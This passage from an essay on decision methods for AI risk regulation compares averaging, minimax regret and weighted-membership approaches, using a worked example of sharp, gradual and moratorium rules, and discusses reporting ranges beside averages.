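Supporters of averaging can reply that minimax regret doesn't avoid the problem of choosing weights. With two options and two cases, it always makes the same choice as averaging at even odds, because both methods compare the same two differences, here 10.5 and 7.2 points. A regulator using minimax regret would therefore ignore even good evidence that the lag will be short. If the long lag had a probability of 20 percent, choosing the gradual rule would raise the average risk from 26.1 to 29.8 percent. To use averaging, the regulator only needs to judge whether that probability is above 41 percent.

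A compromise is to combine the average risk with the worst risk. With a 20 percent chance of the long lag, the regulator would switch to the gradual rule once the worst risk gets more than about 26 percent of the weight. The weight makes the regulator's caution explicit, but someone has to choose it too.

Stating a single probability of catastrophe across several models requires weighting them. Minimax and minimax regret are rules for choosing a policy, and they don't produce such a probability.

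### Objections to robust methods

Robust methods depend on which cases the regulator considers possible. Here, the choice effectively depends on whether those cases include a lag of two doublings. If the regulator decides that the lag can't exceed one doubling, the sharp rule is better in every case, and every method chooses it. Gan similarly counts a developer's or regulator's promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity of safety research that the regulator can't rule out.

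Dominitz and Manski propose replacing the yes-or-no decision about whether a case belongs on the list with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, so raising one does not lower the others. The regulator multiplies the regret in each case by that case's degree. If the case with no lag has degree 1, the regulator switches to the sharp rule once the degree of the long lag falls below about 0.69. Dominitz and Manski accept that the degrees are still subjective. They also find that the same adjustment works badly for minimax, where a case with degree 0 can still affect the choice.

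They allow for a "none of the above" case as well, but the regulator has to assume some limit on what could happen in it. If the risk there could be anywhere from 6.7 to 50 percent under either rule, both rules would have a possible regret of 43.3 points, and minimax regret would not favor either one. If the regulator assumes that the risks under the two rules differ by at most seven points in that case, the gradual rule still has the lower maximum regret.

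Another problem with minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the regulator also considers a moratorium that leaves a 12 percent risk if it comes in time, but raises the risk to 60 percent if it comes late and prolongs the use of a dangerous model. Both figures are invented.

| Rule | Risk with no lag | Risk with a lag of 2 doublings | Largest regret without the moratorium | Largest regret with it |
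|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 20.2% | 50.0% | 10.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Gradual | 27.4% | 39.5% | 7.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Moratorium | 12.0% | 60.0% | – | 20.5 points |

The regulator rejects the moratorium, but having it on the list leads the regulator to switch from the gradual rule to the sharp one. Under averaging or minimax, adding the moratorium to the list would not change how the sharp and gradual rules rank against each other.

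Dominitz and Manski's general approach suggests a reply. They want decision theory to improve actual decisions and don't treat consistency across hypothetical choices as valuable in itself. On this view, if a moratorium really is available, the regulator should consider how much better the moratorium might have done than the policy chosen. The reply is less convincing if someone with an interest in the outcome can add options to the list.

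### Reporting a range beside the average

According to DeCanio and colleagues, climate modellers combine their results into one projection largely because they think policymakers need one. A forecaster of AI risk can publish both the average and the separate results. In the regulator's case, the forecaster would give each rule's average and its range across the two lags, along with the probability of a long lag at which the better rule changes. At even odds the averages differ by less than two points, so someone who saw only those would think the two rules were almost equivalent. The ranges would show how much more the sharp rule depends on the lag.

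A range can also mislead, because its ends depend on which cases the forecaster chose to include. It is therefore not a confidence interval, and the chance that the true risk lies outside it is unknown. Two forecasters could publish ranges of very different widths only because one considered a longer lag. If forecasters list the risk for each response form and lag, along with the weights used in the average, readers can replace any weight they disagree with.
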